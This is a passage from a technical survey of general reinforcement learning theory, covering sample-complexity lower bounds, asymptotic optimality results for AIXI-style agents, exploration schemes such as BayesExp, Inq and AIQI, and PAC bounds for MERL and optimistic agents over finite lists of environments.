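Here |Π| is the number of policies and |X| is the number of states, which the learner can see. The bound holds even if the learner has a generative model, meaning it can choose any state and action and observe what follows without first reaching that state.

The three terms correspond to three ways of learning, which together give an almost matching upper bound using only ordinary attempts that begin at the start. The learner can act at random and judge each policy by the attempts in which the random actions happened to agree with it. This happens with probability A^(−H) for any one policy, which explains the first term. The other two terms come from testing every policy in Π about 1/ε² times and from recording the outcomes for each state and action.

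In general reinforcement learning, the number of states |X| is usually no help, because every history counts as a separate state. A lock with A buttons and H presses, whose observations reveal nothing, has A^H complete sequences of presses, each counted as a separate state. A generative model lets the learner go directly to any of them, but the learner still has to check them all.

Restricting the policies to a class Π can help much more. Li defines the spanning capacity of Π as the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in Π can together reach at any single step of any deterministic MDP. This is how many pairs a single rewarded one can be hidden among while every pair remains reachable by some policy in Π. Suppose that each policy in Π presses the second button in only one particular state and the first button everywhere else. In a lock with 20 presses, these policies can produce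 only 21 different sequences, however many states and policies there are. Li shows that with a generative model, the spanning capacity determines the worst-case sample complexity, up to less important factors. With ordinary attempts, it is still a lower bound, but some classes need more samples than any polynomial in the spanning capacity allows. The restriction also means that the learner competes only with the best policy in Π, which may never open the lock.

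### When early experience supplies the description

Hutter suggests a way to make even a loose bound like 2^K(μ) useful. Let h be the history of the first k steps, and let K(μ | h) be the length of the shortest program that describes μ when given h. If a theorem limits the agent's lifetime errors to 2^K(μ), its errors from step k onwards should be limited to about 2^K(μ | h). This limit is small once the history contains nearly all the information about μ, in any form. For example, if the early observations in OnlyOne revealed the first 15 of the 20 bits of y\*, only 32 candidates would remain, and the agent would make at most 31 further errors. Hutter uses a similar argument to show that AIXI can learn from a teacher's examples.

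The remedy is only partial, because the new bound leaves out errors in the first k steps. It is also sensitive to constants. Changing the programming language can shift K by a fixed number of bits, and ten extra bits add about 3.5 to Solomonoff's bound but multiply 2^K by 1,024. Most importantly, the environment has to provide the information early, and OnlyOne does not. After a million failed actions out of 2^20, the agent still has 48,576 candidates and needs about 15.6 of the original 20 bits to identify the rewarded action.

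## All computable environments: optimal in the limit, but with no bound on when

OnlyOne has a finite bound that is too large to be useful. The class of all computable environments has no uniform bound. We can show this with a small class of environments without traps, constructed here as an illustration.

### A class that is only too large

The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and there is one environment for each finite bit string b. At each step, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives a reward of 0. If b has n bits, the rewarded action is b_t at each step t up to n, and action 0 at every step after that. For b = 101, the rewarded actions are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on.

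No action affects later rewards, and the agent can tell from each reward which action was right. The policy "always play 0" makes no mistakes after step n, so its shortfall is zero from then on. It is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, and its regret never exceeds the number of 1s in b.

Now take any policy and any number of steps m, and choose b by tossing a fair coin m times. What the agent has seen before step t depends only on earlier tosses, so its action at step t is right with probability ½, whatever it is. The policy therefore earns m/2 on average, while the best policy for b earns m:

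average regret over all strings of length m = m − m/2 = m/2

At least one string gives a regret no smaller than the average, so for every policy and every m, some environment in the class gives a regret of at least m/2. An agent that tosses a coin at every step never learns anything and has a regret of exactly m/2 in every environment, so no policy has a lower worst-case regret than this agent.

There is no PAC bound for small tolerances either. Let the discount factor be 0.9, with values normalised to lie between 0 and 1. If the policy picks the wrong action at some step with probability ½ or more, its shortfall there is at least 0.1 · ½ = 0.05. Whichever action the policy favours, the coin toss makes it wrong with probability at least ½, regardless of earlier tosses. A bound of 1,000 bad steps for ε = 0.04 therefore fails for some string of 2,200 bits, because with a random string of that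 length the expected number of bad steps is at least 1,100, and the chance of more than 1,000 is above 99.99%. The same argument with a longer string rules out any larger bound.

Since the agent sees the right answer after every step, this is a prediction problem, and a suitable predictor makes at most about K(b) errors, as it would for a single computable sequence. This bound applies to each environment separately, but K(b) has no upper limit across the class. If we admitted only strings of up to n bits, any agent that plays 0 after step n would have regret of at most n.

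The bit-string environments are all computable and have no uniform bound, so there is no uniform bound for all computable environments.

### Compactness

Lattimore and colleagues treat the question more generally by defining the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy can have between them, after any history. In a compact class, finitely many environments can approximate all the others to within any chosen distance, which makes a PAC bound possible. They also prove that for some non-compact classes, no agent has a finite PAC bound, and they give the class of all computable environments as an example.

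The bit-string class is also non-compact. Any two different environments in it have a last step at which they disagree. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of "always play 0" just before that step differs between them by exactly 0.1. The distance between any two environments is therefore at least 0.1, so none can represent another at an accuracy of 0.04.

However, the theorem shows only that some non-compact classes have no bound. The two-button machines form a non-compact class by the same reasoning, since the value of always pressing right differs by at least 0.1 between any two machines at some point. But they have a PAC bound, because one press at the right time gives the agent all the information it needs. In the bit-string class, by contrast, past experience gives no information about the next bit.

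### Three negative results about the limit

Without uniform bounds, we can still ask whether one agent can eventually become optimal in every computable environment. This was easy for the bit strings because they all end the same way. Lattimore and Hutter studied the question for deterministic computable environments and defined a policy as a deterministic function from histories to actions. In each of their three negative proofs, they assume that a policy is optimal in the limit and work out what it must do in one simple environment. They then construct a second environment in which this policy receives the same rewards but performs badly.

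Their first result is that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, for any computable discount function. With geometric discounting, the two-button machines are enough to show this. On the dud, each scheduled press of the right button loses a fixed amount of value, as it did for the squares agent, so a strongly optimal policy must stop pressing it after some step T. But then the policy never finds the payoff on machine T + 1, where its shortfall stays at ½.

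If the agent's horizon grows with age, a single press of the right button loses less and less value, so the policy could keep trying it occasionally. Lattimore and Hutter consider longer stretches. Pressing right throughout a stretch that carries a quarter of the remaining discounted weight lowers the value by at least 1/8, so the policy must stop doing so after some step T. In their second environment, the right button gives a reward of 0 until the agent completes such a stretch after step T, and a reward of 1 from then on. Pressing right throughout has a value of at least ¾, but the policy never unlocks the reward and gets at most ½. This environment is computable even if the policy isn't, because its construction uses only the number T.

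Weak asymptotic optimality allows the agent to keep exploring, as long as the fraction of time lost goes to zero. The second result is that no computable policy achieves even this. Given a computable policy π, let the environment give reward 0 for the action π would take and 1 for any other. The policy then gets 0 at every step, while the optimal reward is 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) note in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a simple modification extends the argument to random policies, at least for strong optimality. For instance, the environment can reward whichever of two actions the policy is less likely to take, which limits the policy to about ½ per step.

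Lattimore and Hutter do not find the second result very worrying. The hostile environment is roughly as complex as the policy it defeats, and they see no general reason to expect the world to be adversarial in this way. They make an exception for an environment that is itself a learning agent, where each side might need to become ever more complex to stay ahead of the other.

The third result uses the discount 1/(k(k+1)), which gives the agent a very long view. The weight remaining from step t is 1/t, and half of it falls between steps t and 2t. In the first environment, the left button pays ½ and the right button ¼. If a policy pressed right from t to 2t for infinitely many t, its average shortfall over the first 2t steps would exceed 1/64 each time, and it would not be weakly optimal. So for any weakly optimal policy there is some step T after which it never does this. In the second environment,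 the right button pays 1 once the agent has pressed it at every step from some t ≥ T to 2t. The policy never does so and gets at most ½, while pressing right throughout has a value of at least 5/8, so the policy's shortfall is at least 1/8 at every late step. For this discount, then, no policy in Lattimore and Hutter's sense is even weakly optimal, computable or not, because the agent would have to spend a fixed share of its life, again and again, on finding out whether a long effort is worthwhile.

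### Exploring in bursts

Lattimore and Hutter have a positive result for geometric discounting, where the horizon stays the same over time. Their agent works from a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … of all deterministic computable environments. At each step t, it begins an exploration burst with probability 1/t, choosing actions by coin toss for log t steps. At all other times, it takes the best action for the first environment on the list that is consistent with the agent's history.

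This agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment. The proof goes as follows.

1. An environment that has made a wrong prediction never becomes consistent again, and the true environment always stays consistent. The agent's working hypothesis therefore moves only forwards along the list and never passes the true environment, so after some step T it settles on one environment ν.
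2. ν need not be the true environment. Suppose that acting on it loses a positive amount of value on average. Then the steps with a substantial loss are so common that, although bursts become rarer, infinitely many of them begin at such steps.
3. At such a step, ν is wrong about something that matters within the horizon. If it predicted correctly what both its own best plan and the truly best plan would earn, it would not rank the worse one higher. Following one of these plans for h steps therefore contradicts ν, where h is long enough for later rewards to be negligible.
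4. Since h is fixed and log t keeps growing, the bursts eventually become long enough. Each one has a chance of about 2^(−h) of reproducing the revealing plan by luck. With infinitely many attempts, the agent succeeds with probability 1 and discards ν, which contradicts step 1. So acting on ν loses nothing on average.
5. The bursts themselves cost little. In the first million steps the agent explores for only about a hundred, and this fraction goes to zero.

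The bursts must keep getting longer. If none lasted more than ten steps, the agent might never find a reward that requires a longer sequence of actions it has no other reason to try.

This proof gives no rate. Step 1 shows that T exists but gives no way to calculate it, because a false hypothesis can agree with the truth for any length of time before it fails. The later steps would be extremely slow even if T were known. For a discount factor of 0.9 and an average loss of 0.1, Lattimore and Hutter's formula gives h = 36. If log is the natural logarithm, bursts reach this length only after about 4 × 10^15 steps. A burst then reproduces a given plan with probability 2^(−37), so the agent needs about 137 billion suitable bursts on average. Since it starts only about log t bursts in t steps, this takes around e^(137 billion) steps. A better proof might improve these numbers for particular environments,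 but the bit strings rule out any rate for the whole class.

The agent is also incomputable, since no program can produce the list or find the first consistent entry. A program with access to random numbers can run the agent for a smaller class that a program can list, such as finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

### A Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. His result covers every Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments. According to Leike, Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". At some point, the agent's current strategy is good enough that further exploration isn't worth the reward it expects to lose by exploring.

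Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through an example that uses the two-button machines. With machines numbered from 1, the prior gives the dud a weight of ½ and machine k a weight of 1/(2k(k+1)), so machine 1 has a weight of ¼. The discount factor is 0.9. At step 1, never trying the right button has a value of ½. Pressing it once, and staying with it only if it pays, has an expected value of

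¼ · 1 + ¾ · 0.9 · ½ = 0.5875

so the Bayes-optimal agent explores at first. Now suppose that it presses the right button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out the first 100 machines and raises the dud's weight to 101/102, or about 99%. Pressing right again would give at most 0.45 on the dud and at most 1 on any other machine, so its expected value is at most

(101/102) · 0.45 + 1/102 ≈ 0.455

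This is less than the ½ that the left button guarantees. Pressing left brings no new evidence, so the comparison never changes and the agent never tries the right button again. On machine 1,001 it then misses half of the available reward forever.

Unlike a dogmatic prior, this one is reasonable and does not make the agent expect hell if it explores. Stopping maximises the agent's expected reward, since the machines on which stopping is a mistake had a combined prior weight of less than 0.5%. Asymptotic optimality conflicts with maximising expected reward because it requires success on every machine in the class, however improbable.

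### Exploring for information

One remedy is to make a Bayesian agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter proposed in 2014 and Leike later revised, does this using expected information gain, a measure of how far the agent expects its posterior weights to move if it explores. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, BayesExp explores for a stretch related to its horizon whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold, which it lowers over time. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so it explores less and less often. When the agent is not exploring, its beliefs about the results of every course of action are approximately right. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, as is an agent based on Thompson sampling.

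The proof of Lattimore and Hutter's first theorem does not rule out strong asymptotic optimality for random policies. It depends on a step T after which the policy never explores again, or never for long enough. A strongly optimal policy must have such a step if it is deterministic, but a random one can keep exploring with probability 1/t at step t, as the fading agent did on the two-button machines.

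A fixed schedule is not enough for all computable environments, though. Suppose the right button unlocks a permanent reward of 1, but only if the agent presses it at step 2, 4, 8, 16 or some later power of two. The fading agent presses it at these steps with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so it has about a 29% chance of missing them all. Slower fading would help here, but the opportunities in another environment can be even rarer.

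The 2019 agent of Cohen and colleagues, called Inq for "inquisitive", explores more when it expects to learn more. For every length m, it considers the m-step plan, or expedition, with the highest expected information gain. At each step it takes the next action of such an expedition with a probability proportional to that gain, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m+1)), and it also considers continuing expeditions that it could have begun earlier. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. Inq never commits to a whole expedition, because its value would then drop sharply whenever it began a long one.

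Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded, as it is with geometric discounting. The proof starts from the fact that the posterior weight of the true environment almost surely stays above some positive number. Because the prior has finite entropy, Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero. That probability depends on information gain, so the gain from even the most informative m-step expedition also goes to zero. Inq's predictions for the next m steps then become accurate for every course of action, including those it doesn't take. When m covers the horizon, acting on these predictions is nearly optimal.

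Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would fail if its horizon kept growing, because the horizon might grow faster than the agent can learn about distant consequences. They also suspect, more tentatively, that no agent could succeed with a growing horizon.

There is again no rate. The proof does contain one explicit quantity. Let ρ(t) be the probability, capped as above, with which Inq takes the first action of an m-step expedition at step t. Then

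expected sum of ρ(t)^(m+1) over all steps ≤ m · η · Ent(w) / w(μ)

where η is a constant that sets how readily Inq explores, Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior and w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. This limits how much Inq explores in total but not when, and the agent doesn't know w(μ). Since w(μ) can be arbitrarily small, the limit is not uniform either. Long expeditions are also extremely unlikely. For m = 10 the probability is at most 1/1,100 per step, so the chance that Inq decides on the same ten-step expedition ten times in a row is at most about 4 × 10^(−31).

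### An agent without a model of its environment

All the agents so far maintain hypotheses about how the environment works. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that this isn't necessary. Its agent, AIQI, predicts only its future discounted reward after each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random.

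The theorem is for geometric discounting with factor γ and a chosen tolerance ε. It guarantees that the shortfall is eventually at most ε with probability 1, under these conditions:

- the exploration probability τ is at most ε(1−γ)/10
- AIQI rounds the rewards it predicts to a scale with at least 10/(ε(1−γ)) levels
- it adds up rewards over H steps, where the weight beyond H is at most ε(1−γ)/10
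- each of its predictors learns from returns that are N steps apart, with N at least H + log(ε/5)/log γ
- the hypotheses that AIQI mixes include the true distribution of its own returns, for every environment in the class

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first four conditions are τ ≤ 0.001, at least 1,000 levels, H = 66 and N ≥ 104.

The last condition, a form of realizability known as a grain of truth, is harder to meet. AIQI's returns depend on its own behaviour, which depends on its predictions, so the hypotheses must include a correct description of a process that contains the agent itself. Kim and Lee point to a known solution, reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device. A program with such an oracle must then also be able to simulate the environment.

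The guarantee is weaker than Inq's because the shortfall only has to stay below ε, not vanish. AIQI resembles the steady agent in this respect because it never stops exploring. Kim and Lee note that, by Lattimore and Hutter's first theorem, no deterministic policy can meet even this weaker guarantee when ε is below ¼.

The explicit conditions fix only the agent's settings, not the time at which the shortfall falls below ε. That time comes from a general theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which shows that the predictions of such a mixture converge to the truth but gives no rate. In the example above with two actions, the proof's guarantee applies only once the error in the predicted probabilities is below about 10^(−129).

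### When trying everything is fatal

All of these agents need to explore without end, which is harmless on the two-button machines. Cohen and colleagues prove that in more dangerous environments the requirement is ruinous. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and the true environment contains no heaven, then for any event E the following holds with probability 1:

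E happens, or E becomes inaccessible

An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to recognisable situations in which some fixed computable k-step plan would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or ends up unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to destroy itself.

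The proof rests on a lemma that the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that recurs forever. Suppose instead that it carries out some plan in such a situation only n − 1 times. There is a computable environment that is identical to the true one until the agent carries out the plan there for the nth time, after which every reward is 1. The agent never makes that nth attempt, so it can't tell the two environments apart. In the second environment, it repeatedly misses the chance to make every later reward 1, so its shortfall does not vanish, which contradicts its asymptotic optimality. If each attempt at a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 459 separate attempts with a probability of less than 1%, and infinitely many with probability zero.

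As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful every day.

The argument needs two assumptions. First, the true environment must not offer near-maximal value in the limit, because an agent that already receives it has no reason to try anything else. Cohen and colleagues say that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption. Second, the agent must succeed in every computable environment, including those where the nth repetition of a fatal-looking plan leads to near-maximal value. If a theorist excludes these environments, the agent no longer has to try everything, but the theorist must justify the exclusion. For agents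 that are only weakly optimal, the same conclusion holds for dangers that arise in a positive fraction of all steps.

This applies to the dud with the third button, which cuts the power. An agent that is weakly or strongly optimal in all computable environments eventually presses that button with probability 1, so its average reward goes to zero and its regret divided by m goes to ½. This single environment gives every asymptotically optimal agent linear regret, whereas in the bit-string class the environment that defeats a policy depends on m. AIXI may avoid linear regret here, because it can decide that pressing the third button isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues therefore regard its failure to keep exploring as reasonable.

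## A known finite list of environments: a PAC bound with no other assumption

If the environment can be any computable one, no bound exists on how long an agent takes to learn to act well. A bound does exist if the agent has a finite list of N environments that includes the true one. Lattimore and colleagues prove a PAC bound for this case with an algorithm called Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL). N, the tolerance ε, the failure probability δ and the discount factor γ determine its size.

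The environments on the list can be of any kind, even ones with traps, since falling into a trap counts as a single error under the PAC criterion. Apart from the finite list, the theorem needs only the usual technical conditions, such as geometric discounting and rewards between 0 and 1.

Values in this section are unnormalised discounted sums of rewards and range from 0 to 1/(1−γ). The running example has N = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, so values range from 0 to 10. A tolerance of 0.1 here corresponds to 0.01 on the normalised scale of the earlier sections.

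### How MERL explores

MERL keeps a list of surviving models, which at first contains all N environments. It then repeats the following steps.

1. It takes the optimal policy of each surviving model and asks every surviving model what return that policy would earn over the next d steps. It picks the policy and the two models for which these predictions differ most. Here d = ln(8/((1−γ)ε))/(1−γ), which is 67 steps in the example, and rewards beyond d steps add at most ε/8.
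2. If the gap between the two predictions is at most ε/4, MERL exploits. For one step it follows the optimal policy of the first surviving model, and then it goes back to step 1.
3. If the gap is larger, MERL explores. It follows the chosen policy for d steps and records the return R that it actually receives.
4. It adds (1−γ)·(prediction − R) to the error score of the model that predicted more, and (1−γ)·(R − prediction) to the score of the model that predicted less.
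5. It eliminates a model whose score over E exploration phases reaches √(2E · ln(E/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ (about 5.5 millionths in the example).

MERL checks a model's score only when E has grown by a fixed percentage since the last check, about 9% for ten models. It also keeps separate scores for gaps of different sizes, with each size class covering a factor of two.

Suppose the true environment is still on the list. Its prediction lies between the two extremes, so each of the two models has an average error of zero or more, and at least one is wrong by more than ε/8. A steady error makes a score grow in proportion to E, while the threshold grows only slightly faster than √E, so the score eventually reaches the threshold. In the example, a model that is wrong by 5 in every phase lasts about 140 phases, and one that is wrong by only ε/8 lasts about 38 million.

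Algorithms for MDPs usually discard a model when its transition probabilities are too far from the recorded frequencies. MERL can't do this because no history occurs twice. Instead, it scores a model by adding up results from exploration phases, which start from different histories and may follow different policies. The true model's prediction is right on average whatever the history and policy, so each term in its score has mean zero given the past. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a sum is likely to be from zero, even if the terms all have different distributions.

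### The theorem and its three lemmas

Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which MERL is more than ε below the optimum is at most of the order of

N / (ε²(1−γ)³) · log²( N / (δε(1−γ)) )

up to smaller logarithmic factors. The proof has three parts.

- With probability at least 1 − δ/4, MERL never eliminates the true model. By Azuma's inequality, the true model fails a check after E phases with probability at most δ₁/E. The checks are far enough apart for these probabilities to add up to less than δ/4.
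- With probability at least 1 − δ/4, the number of exploration phases is at most a constant times N/(ε²(1−γ)²), apart from logarithms. This is the hardest part conceptually. At least one of the two models compared in a phase is wrong by half the gap or more, but MERL doesn't know which, so a model can take part in many phases in which it predicts correctly. The proof shows that if there were too many phases, some model would have been wrong in a large enough share of its own phases to be eliminated earlier.
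- With probability at least 1 − δ/2, there is a similar limit on the bad steps that occur while MERL exploits.

Such steps can occur because the agent's value also reflects reward it may lose by exploring soon. MERL exploits only when the surviving models nearly agree about every candidate policy, and the policy it then follows is within 5ε/8 of the best, so the shortfall can exceed ε only if the agent has a substantial chance of exploring within the next d steps. This cannot happen often without exploration starting, and the number of exploration phases is already limited. This third part would be unnecessary if the criterion counted only bad actions, and not steps on which the agent is likely to act badly soon.

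### What the bound amounts to

In the example, the leading term is 10/(0.1² · 0.1³), or a million steps. The constants in the proof multiply this by 2^16 = 65,536, by a squared logarithm of about 890, by 6.7 for the exact length of the phases and by 10 for the size classes of the gap. The result is about 4 × 10^15 steps, or roughly 124 million years at one step per second.

The cubed factor (1−γ)³ comes partly from the scale of ε. With a normalised tolerance ε′ = ε(1−γ), the leading term is N/(ε′²(1−γ)). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the leading term by 1,000 if ε stays at 0.1, but only by 10 if ε′ stays at 0.01.

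MERL can be slow even when it does much better than its bound. Suppose the list contains two-button machines 1 to 9 and the dud, and the dud is the true environment. The largest gap is for always pressing right, which is worth almost 10 on machine 1 and 0 on the dud, so MERL presses right for 67 steps and receives nothing. This rules out all nine machines, but MERL only adds about 1 to the score of machine 1. MERL eliminates a machine only after it fails 32 such phases, and each phase tests only one machine, so MERL presses right for about 19,000 steps before it settles on the left button. The steady agent needed at most 343 bad steps at the same tolerance, with probability above 95%, although its class contained infinitely many machines.

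Computation time is another problem. Lattimore and colleagues note that finding the optimal policies can take time exponential in the horizon, even if each model's probabilities are available immediately.

BayesExp, which the previous section described for infinite classes, began as an improvement on MERL for finite lists. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) give all N models equal weight and form their mixture. For each candidate policy, the agent compares each model's predicted distribution of observations and rewards over the next d steps with the mixture's. If any model differs from the mixture by more than ε(1−γ)/4 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the agent explores with that policy for d steps. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. After each exploration phase, the agent adds each model's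 squared distance from the mixture to that model's score and eliminates models whose score exceeds ln(4N/δ²). The true model is unlikely to exceed this threshold, because the mixture's predictions quickly become accurate for the actions the agent takes.

With probability at least 1 − δ, BayesExp has at most

416 · N · d / (ε²(1−γ)²) · ln(4N/δ²)

bad steps, where d is now 68 in the example. This gives about 27 billion, less than a hundred-thousandth of the bound for MERL. Lattimore and Hutter point out that MERL compares only two models per phase and judges them by rewards alone.

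BayesExp also learns faster when the models are easy to tell apart. Suppose there are ten levers and that in environment k, lever k pays 1 with probability ½ and each of the others pays 1 with probability ½ − Δ. For γ = 0, δ = 0.05 and any tolerance up to Δ, the bound is about 30,000 bad steps if Δ = 0.1 and under 1,900 if Δ = 0.4.

### Why the factor N remains

OnlyOne already showed that a deterministic agent may need N − 1 errors to find the true environment among N. Lattimore and colleagues show that the dependence on ε and γ is also unavoidable, using an MDP with four states and N actions adapted from *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012).

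The agent starts in a waiting state, where its actions have no effect, and stays there for about 1/(1−γ) steps on average. It then reaches a decision state, where its action leads either to a good state with reward 1 or to a bad state with reward 0. The agent stays in that good or bad state for about 1/(1−γ) steps before the process repeats. Each outcome has probability ½, except that in environment k, action k leads to the good state with probability about ½ + ε(1−γ).

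In the example, the best action succeeds 51% of the time and the others 50%. This difference of 0.01 is multiplied by about ten steps of reward, so a wrong choice loses about ε = 0.1. The three factors in the bound arise as follows.

- To tell 51% from 50%, the agent needs about 1/0.01² = 10,000 attempts. This is the factor 1/(ε²(1−γ)²).
- There are ten actions to test, which makes 100,000 attempts. A theorem of Mannor and Tsitsiklis about bandit problems shows that no method of choosing among the actions can do fundamentally better.
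- If the agent is going to choose wrongly, its value is already too low while it waits, so each of the ten or so waiting steps counts as a bad step. This gives a million.

The last factor comes from how the criterion counts mistakes, since no action in the waiting state can be one. In the 2012 paper, Lattimore and Hutter call this refinement "intuitively easy, but technically somewhat annoying", because a policy may plan a mistake on some waiting steps and not on others.

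In their 2014 paper, Lattimore and Hutter raise the lower bound to order N/(ε²(1−γ)³) · log(N/δ), using environments that change over time. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 or 0 at random and is on average slightly better or worse, and in environment k the better of the two actions changes at step kL, for some large L. Only the random action gives evidence of this change, so the agent has to test it again in each period of L steps. To be right in all N periods with probability 1 − δ, the agent must keep its error probability in each period to about δ/N, which explains the extra log N. For ordinary bandits, whose probabilities stay fixed, some algorithms avoid this factor. The 2014 upper bound for BayesExp is larger only by a factor of log(1/(ε(1−γ))), so no algorithm can do much better on the worst possible list of N environments.

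### Covering an infinite class with a finite list

The result also extends to classes that are compact under the distance from the previous section, which is the largest difference in value that any policy can have between two environments after any history. Lattimore and colleagues cover such a class with an ε-cover, a finite set of balls of radius ε, and a modified version of MERL keeps a score for each ball. It calculates each error using the member of the ball that best fits the received return, and it eliminates whole balls. The earlier bound then holds for a tolerance of 2ε, with N as the number of balls.

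For example, suppose a machine has one button, which gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability p. Its value is p/(1−γ), which lies between 0 and 10. A ball of radius 0.1 covers a range of 0.2, so fifty balls cover the infinite class of such machines.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, describe a richer compact class of environments, which become MDPs once a suitable rule assigns a state to each history. The agent has a finite list of possible rules but doesn't know which one is right or what the resulting MDP's probabilities are.

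The distance is strict because it takes the worst case over all histories and policies, including those unlikely to matter. For example, two-button machines 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 are far apart even though they behave identically for the first 999,999 steps.

Covers also grow quickly with the number of unknown quantities. Covering ten buttons with independent probabilities takes at least 50^10 balls, or about 10^17, although the agent could simply test the buttons one at a time. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for MDPs, where a natural cover gives a bound exponential in the number of states, while the best algorithms need at most quadratically many steps in that number. The bounds differ because one observed transition gives information about a large share of the models at once, which a bound based on the number of models does not take into account.

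### Optimism instead of pure exploration

Sunehag and Hutter object to the way MERL explores. They consider it irrational to try an option worth at most 0.3 when another is sure to give 0.9, merely because the first is more uncertain. MERL as defined in its pseudo-code would not make this choice, because it explores only with policies that are optimal in some surviving model, and the worse option is optimal in none. But it can make a milder version of the same choice. Suppose that option A is worth 0.75 and B 0.7 in one model, and that A is worth 0 and B 0.8 in the other. MERL tries A, because the models' predictions differ more for A (by 0.75) than for B (by 0.1). An agent that starts with B loses at most 0.05, and if B turns out to be worth 0.7, it learns that A is better.

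This second agent, from Sunehag and Hutter, is optimistic, meaning that it assumes the most favourable environment that the evidence still allows. Given a finite list of deterministic environments, it considers every policy in each environment consistent with its history and picks the pair with the highest value. It follows that policy until an observation contradicts the chosen environment, and then picks again.

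The guarantee has a short proof. The optimistic model predicts a value at least as high as the best policy can earn in the true environment, because the true environment is one of the candidates. If no observation contradicts the model during the next effective horizon, the agent earns the predicted value to within ε, because rewards after the horizon are worth at most ε. A step can therefore be bad only if a contradiction follows within the horizon. Each contradiction removes at least one model and the true one always remains, so there are at most N − 1 contradictions. In the example, the horizon is 44 steps, so at most 9 · 44 = 396 steps are bad. The bound has no failure probability and depends only logarithmically on ε.

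On the list of nine machines and the dud, the optimistic agent presses right at steps 1 to 9, disproving one machine each time, and then always presses left. If the list contained all the two-button machines, the agent would press right forever on the dud, because at every step t, pressing right would still give an immediate reward on machine t. An optimistic agent therefore needs a limit on the number of contradictions. For infinite lists, Sunehag and Hutter let the agent add models gradually, with a new one allowed only while the number of steps on which the current models disagreed substantially is below a growing threshold. The error bounds then depend on how fast models are added.

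Random environments are harder because an observation rarely rules out a model. One version of the optimistic agent drops a model when the probability it assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest assigned by any model. With probability at least 1 − z(N−1), the agent's shortfall goes to zero, but the theorem gives no rate. Another version combines optimistic choices with MERL's elimination rule. Sunehag and Hutter prove a PAC bound of order N/ε² for it, up to logarithmic factors, but only for γ = 0, where only the next reward counts. They conjecture that MERL's bound also holds for this agent when γ is larger. They expect the proof to be harder than the one for MERL, which was already difficult and relied on MERL's design.

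*Reinforcement Learning with Polynomial Learning Rate in Parameterized Models* (Dyagilev, Mannor and Shimkin) had already analysed an optimistic agent for random environments and γ above 0, but only for lists of MDPs. The agent eliminates a model when its likelihood falls too far below that of the likeliest one. The bound on the number of bad steps is linear in the number of models N, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of states. Its leading term, N/(ε³(1−γ)⁶), grows much faster than MERL's, but its constants are smaller. In the example, it gives about 4 × 10^14 steps, a tenth of MERL's figure, but for γ = 0.99 MERL's bound is smaller.

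### Environments built from laws

Sunehag and Hutter also reduce the factor N for classes whose environments have parts in common. They treat each observation, including the reward, as a list of features. A law is a rule that predicts some of these features from the history and the current action, perhaps only in certain situations. A set of laws defines an environment if its laws together predict every feature in every situation and their predictions never conflict. The class consists of all environments that sets of the available laws can define.

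When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can discard every environment that uses it. The earlier proof for the optimistic agent then works with laws in place of environments. If there are M laws and every environment needs at least l of them, there are at most M − l contradictions, and each causes errors for at most one effective horizon.

A deterministic MDP with 10 states, 2 actions and known rewards could be any of 10^20 environments, because each of the 20 combinations of state and action can lead to any of the 10 states. All of these environments can be generated from 200 laws of the form "action a in state s leads to state s′" and one law for the rewards. Each environment uses 21 of these laws, so the limit on contradictions falls from 10^20 − 1 to 180. In fact, the agent meets at most 20 contradictions, because its first attempt at an action in a state refutes all nine wrong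 laws about that combination.

Because laws are required never to disagree, a single wrong prediction refutes a law for good. If an environment could override one of its laws in some situations, a wrong prediction by that law would refute only the environment, and we would have to keep the law.

The theorem covers deterministic laws, and Sunehag and Hutter (2015) extend it to random ones in a companion paper, again with bounds linear in the number of laws. Dyagilev and colleagues use a similar idea for systems made of separate parts, such as several parallel queues. If each queue has 10 possible arrival rates, six queues have a million combinations. But when the agent can observe the variables that connect the parts, it can learn about each queue separately, and the error bound grows roughly linearly with the number of queues.

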